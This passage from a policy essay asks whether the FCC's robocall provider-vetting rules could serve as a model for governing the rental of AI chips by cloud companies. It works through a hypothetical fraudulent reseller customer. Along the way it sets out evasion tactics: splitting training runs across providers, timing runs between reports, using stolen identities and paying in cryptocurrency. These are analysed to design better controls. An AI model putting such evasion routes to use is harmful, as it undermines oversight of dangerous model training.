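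Losing access to chips may deter a company more than a fine would. Stan, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed people, writes that sellers of Nvidia chips have told "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, that they will not sell them chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. This is the best evidence so far that suppliers with something to lose will police their resellers.

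The sellers' condition is also evidence of excessive caution, because it shuts out some lawful business, much as critics feared telephone companies would. The November rule requires a licence only above a threshold of about 760 H100 chips, and Nvidia had refused only customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. The condition is fairly simple to apply, since a company's headquarters is usually on record. The same pressure might work less well against a customer with a false identity.

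### How much delay is tolerable

Under the telephone regime, enforcers learn from repeated violations. Smartbiz allegedly received hundreds of notices before Florida won its case, and the car-warranty callers placed billions of calls before the FCC acted. The delay was frustrating, but each additional call did limited harm. Enforcers of a regime against hackers could learn in a similar way, although each attack might do much more harm than a call.

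*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year. A customer with 5,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in 60 days, so a training run of that size could start and finish between two reports. The customer could then copy the finished model elsewhere, and closing the account would not undo the training.

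Egan and Heim suggested a quicker method, in which cloud companies count chip-hours as customers use them and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. A warning set at one tenth of a threshold of 10^25 operations would come on day 6. But if the customer split the work equally among ten cloud companies, none would get a warning until day 60. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that its audits would probably need a system for cloud companies to share information.

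### A false identity in the chain

Suppose a company calling itself Orchard Protein Labs asks the Singapore reseller for 2,000 chips for 60 days to design medicines. The passport it submits as its director's is genuine, but somebody stole it from a chemist in Leeds. The people behind Orchard actually want to train a model that breaks into computer systems. The reseller, honest but careless, files a copy of the passport, takes payment and starts the job on chips it rents from an American cloud company.

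Under a duty modelled on the current KYUP rule, the cloud company has to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the reseller isn't using its service for a high volume of illegal computing. It finds the reseller on the register, reads a plan that promises identity checks, and sees no complaints, which is probably enough to comply. The FCC wrote the high-volume test for calls, and it fits badly here because Orchard needs only one job. Orchard finishes its run without the cloud company ever hearing of it.

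Under **a duty modelled on the 2026 proposal**, the reseller would probably pass. The cloud company would examine the reseller's owners, bank details and former names, and speak to a manager, and all the answers would be true. It would have to refuse the reseller if it learned that the reseller had no means of making its own customers obey the law. Detailed questions might reveal how carelessly the reseller handles passports, but the FCC itself asks how far a provider can establish such things.

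Monitoring gives the cloud company a better chance. The reseller had described its customers as universities and small firms that rent fewer than 100 chips each, and now 2,000 chips are working together day and night. Suppose the cloud company notices on day 10 and asks for an explanation. The reseller sends the passport copy, which looks fine. A call to the chemist's real employer would expose the fraud, but the proposal requires conversations only with the reseller's owners or managers.

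If the cloud company still had doubts, it might take the 30 days that the FCC is considering and then give five business days' notice. By then, day 47, Orchard would have finished 78 percent of its run. Under the 72-hour limit that ZipDX suggested for telephone companies, and with no notice period, the cloud company would stop the job on day 13, with 22 percent done. In either case, Orchard could take its partly trained model to another reseller.

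Other versions of the story would end differently:

| Change to the example | Duty modelled on the current rule | Duty modelled on the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller is not on the register | The cloud company refuses it | The cloud company refuses it |
| The reseller is a renamed company that the cloud company dropped last year | It probably gets in | The cloud company probably recognises its owners or bank details |
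| Victims have reported a few attacks from the reseller's servers | The cloud company can argue that the volume is low | The cloud company has to evaluate the reports and respond |
| Orchard pays the reseller in cryptocurrency | The cloud company doesn't see the payment | The cloud company examines only the reseller's own payments |
| Orchard rents 200 chips through each of ten resellers with different suppliers | Nobody is likely to notice | Nobody is likely to notice unless the suppliers compare records |

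Investigators could also find Orchard by tracing its payments. At $2 an hour, its chips cost about $5.8 million, and whoever stole the passport has to get that money through a bank. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial intelligence is well suited to finding training that someone has split up. It compares the tactic to breaking a bank transaction into amounts too small to report, which money-laundering investigators know how to detect. But its example is a secret project costing about $441 million to match one of Meta's Llama models. Orchard's $5.8 million payment for ordinary cloud services would be less conspicuous.

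### Copy the model, add earlier checks, or reject it

People who want to copy the telephone model can argue that waiting does harm, since the government ordered a rule on foreign cloud customers in 2021 and it is still unfinished. The FCC's early rules were weak, but they produced a register and thousands of tracebacks. Those records later helped outsiders and state attorneys general identify the companies that kept appearing in them. Most of the records that *Governing Through the Cloud* would rely on already exist, so a basic regime could start at fairly low cost.

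This argument works well for hacking, because victims complain, the same resellers are likely to turn up repeatedly, and investigators can learn from each case. It is much weaker for secret training, because the telephone regime has been slowest at the stage where a compute regime would need to be fast.

Others would copy the model only if the checks came before access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which only verified and approved users could get the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. In the example, a vetting firm that contacted the chemist before the job began would have stopped Orchard without anyone having to detect its training. The check might take a week and cost a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with a $5.8 million contract.

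ICLE objects to fixed checks in telephony partly because they burden the roughly 99 percent of customers who pose little risk. That objection is much weaker if the checks apply only to customers who want thousands of chips. ICLE's warning that criminals will study the checks still applies, since a well-funded group could buy a real company with an established history. The threshold would also have to count a customer's rentals across all resellers, or Orchard could stay below it by splitting its order.

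Providers may also refuse customers by mistake. In its May 2026 notice, the FCC suggests that telephone companies can settle disputes over refusals among themselves. The same approach would be risky for AI developers, because a cloud company may sell its own AI services and have a reason to turn away a competitor. An independent and fairly quick appeal would help.

One argument against applying the robocall model to compute is that cloud companies can see less of what their customers are doing than phone carriers can. A carrier can notice that a provider's calls last 11 seconds, but a cloud company sees only that its chips are busy, and an AI model that designs medicines may look much like one that writes malicious software. Without complaints or suspicious patterns to act on, suppliers might respond to a vague duty by collecting paperwork and refusing foreign customers. *Comprehensive AI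 governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring customers' activities on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a refused customer could turn to other providers or countries. An article in Lawfare warned that the Biden administration's cloud rules could make allies worry about privacy and the reach of American law, which might encourage their companies to buy elsewhere.

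These are strong reasons not to punish a cloud company for every bad customer it fails to detect, but they count mainly against duties that depend on recognising misuse after it has started. A cloud company can ask who a customer is before handing over 2,000 chips, even if it doesn't understand the customer's computing. The risk that customers will go elsewhere is harder to dismiss. The November rule covers American chips abroad, but that will help less if chips made without American technology become good enough to train the same models.
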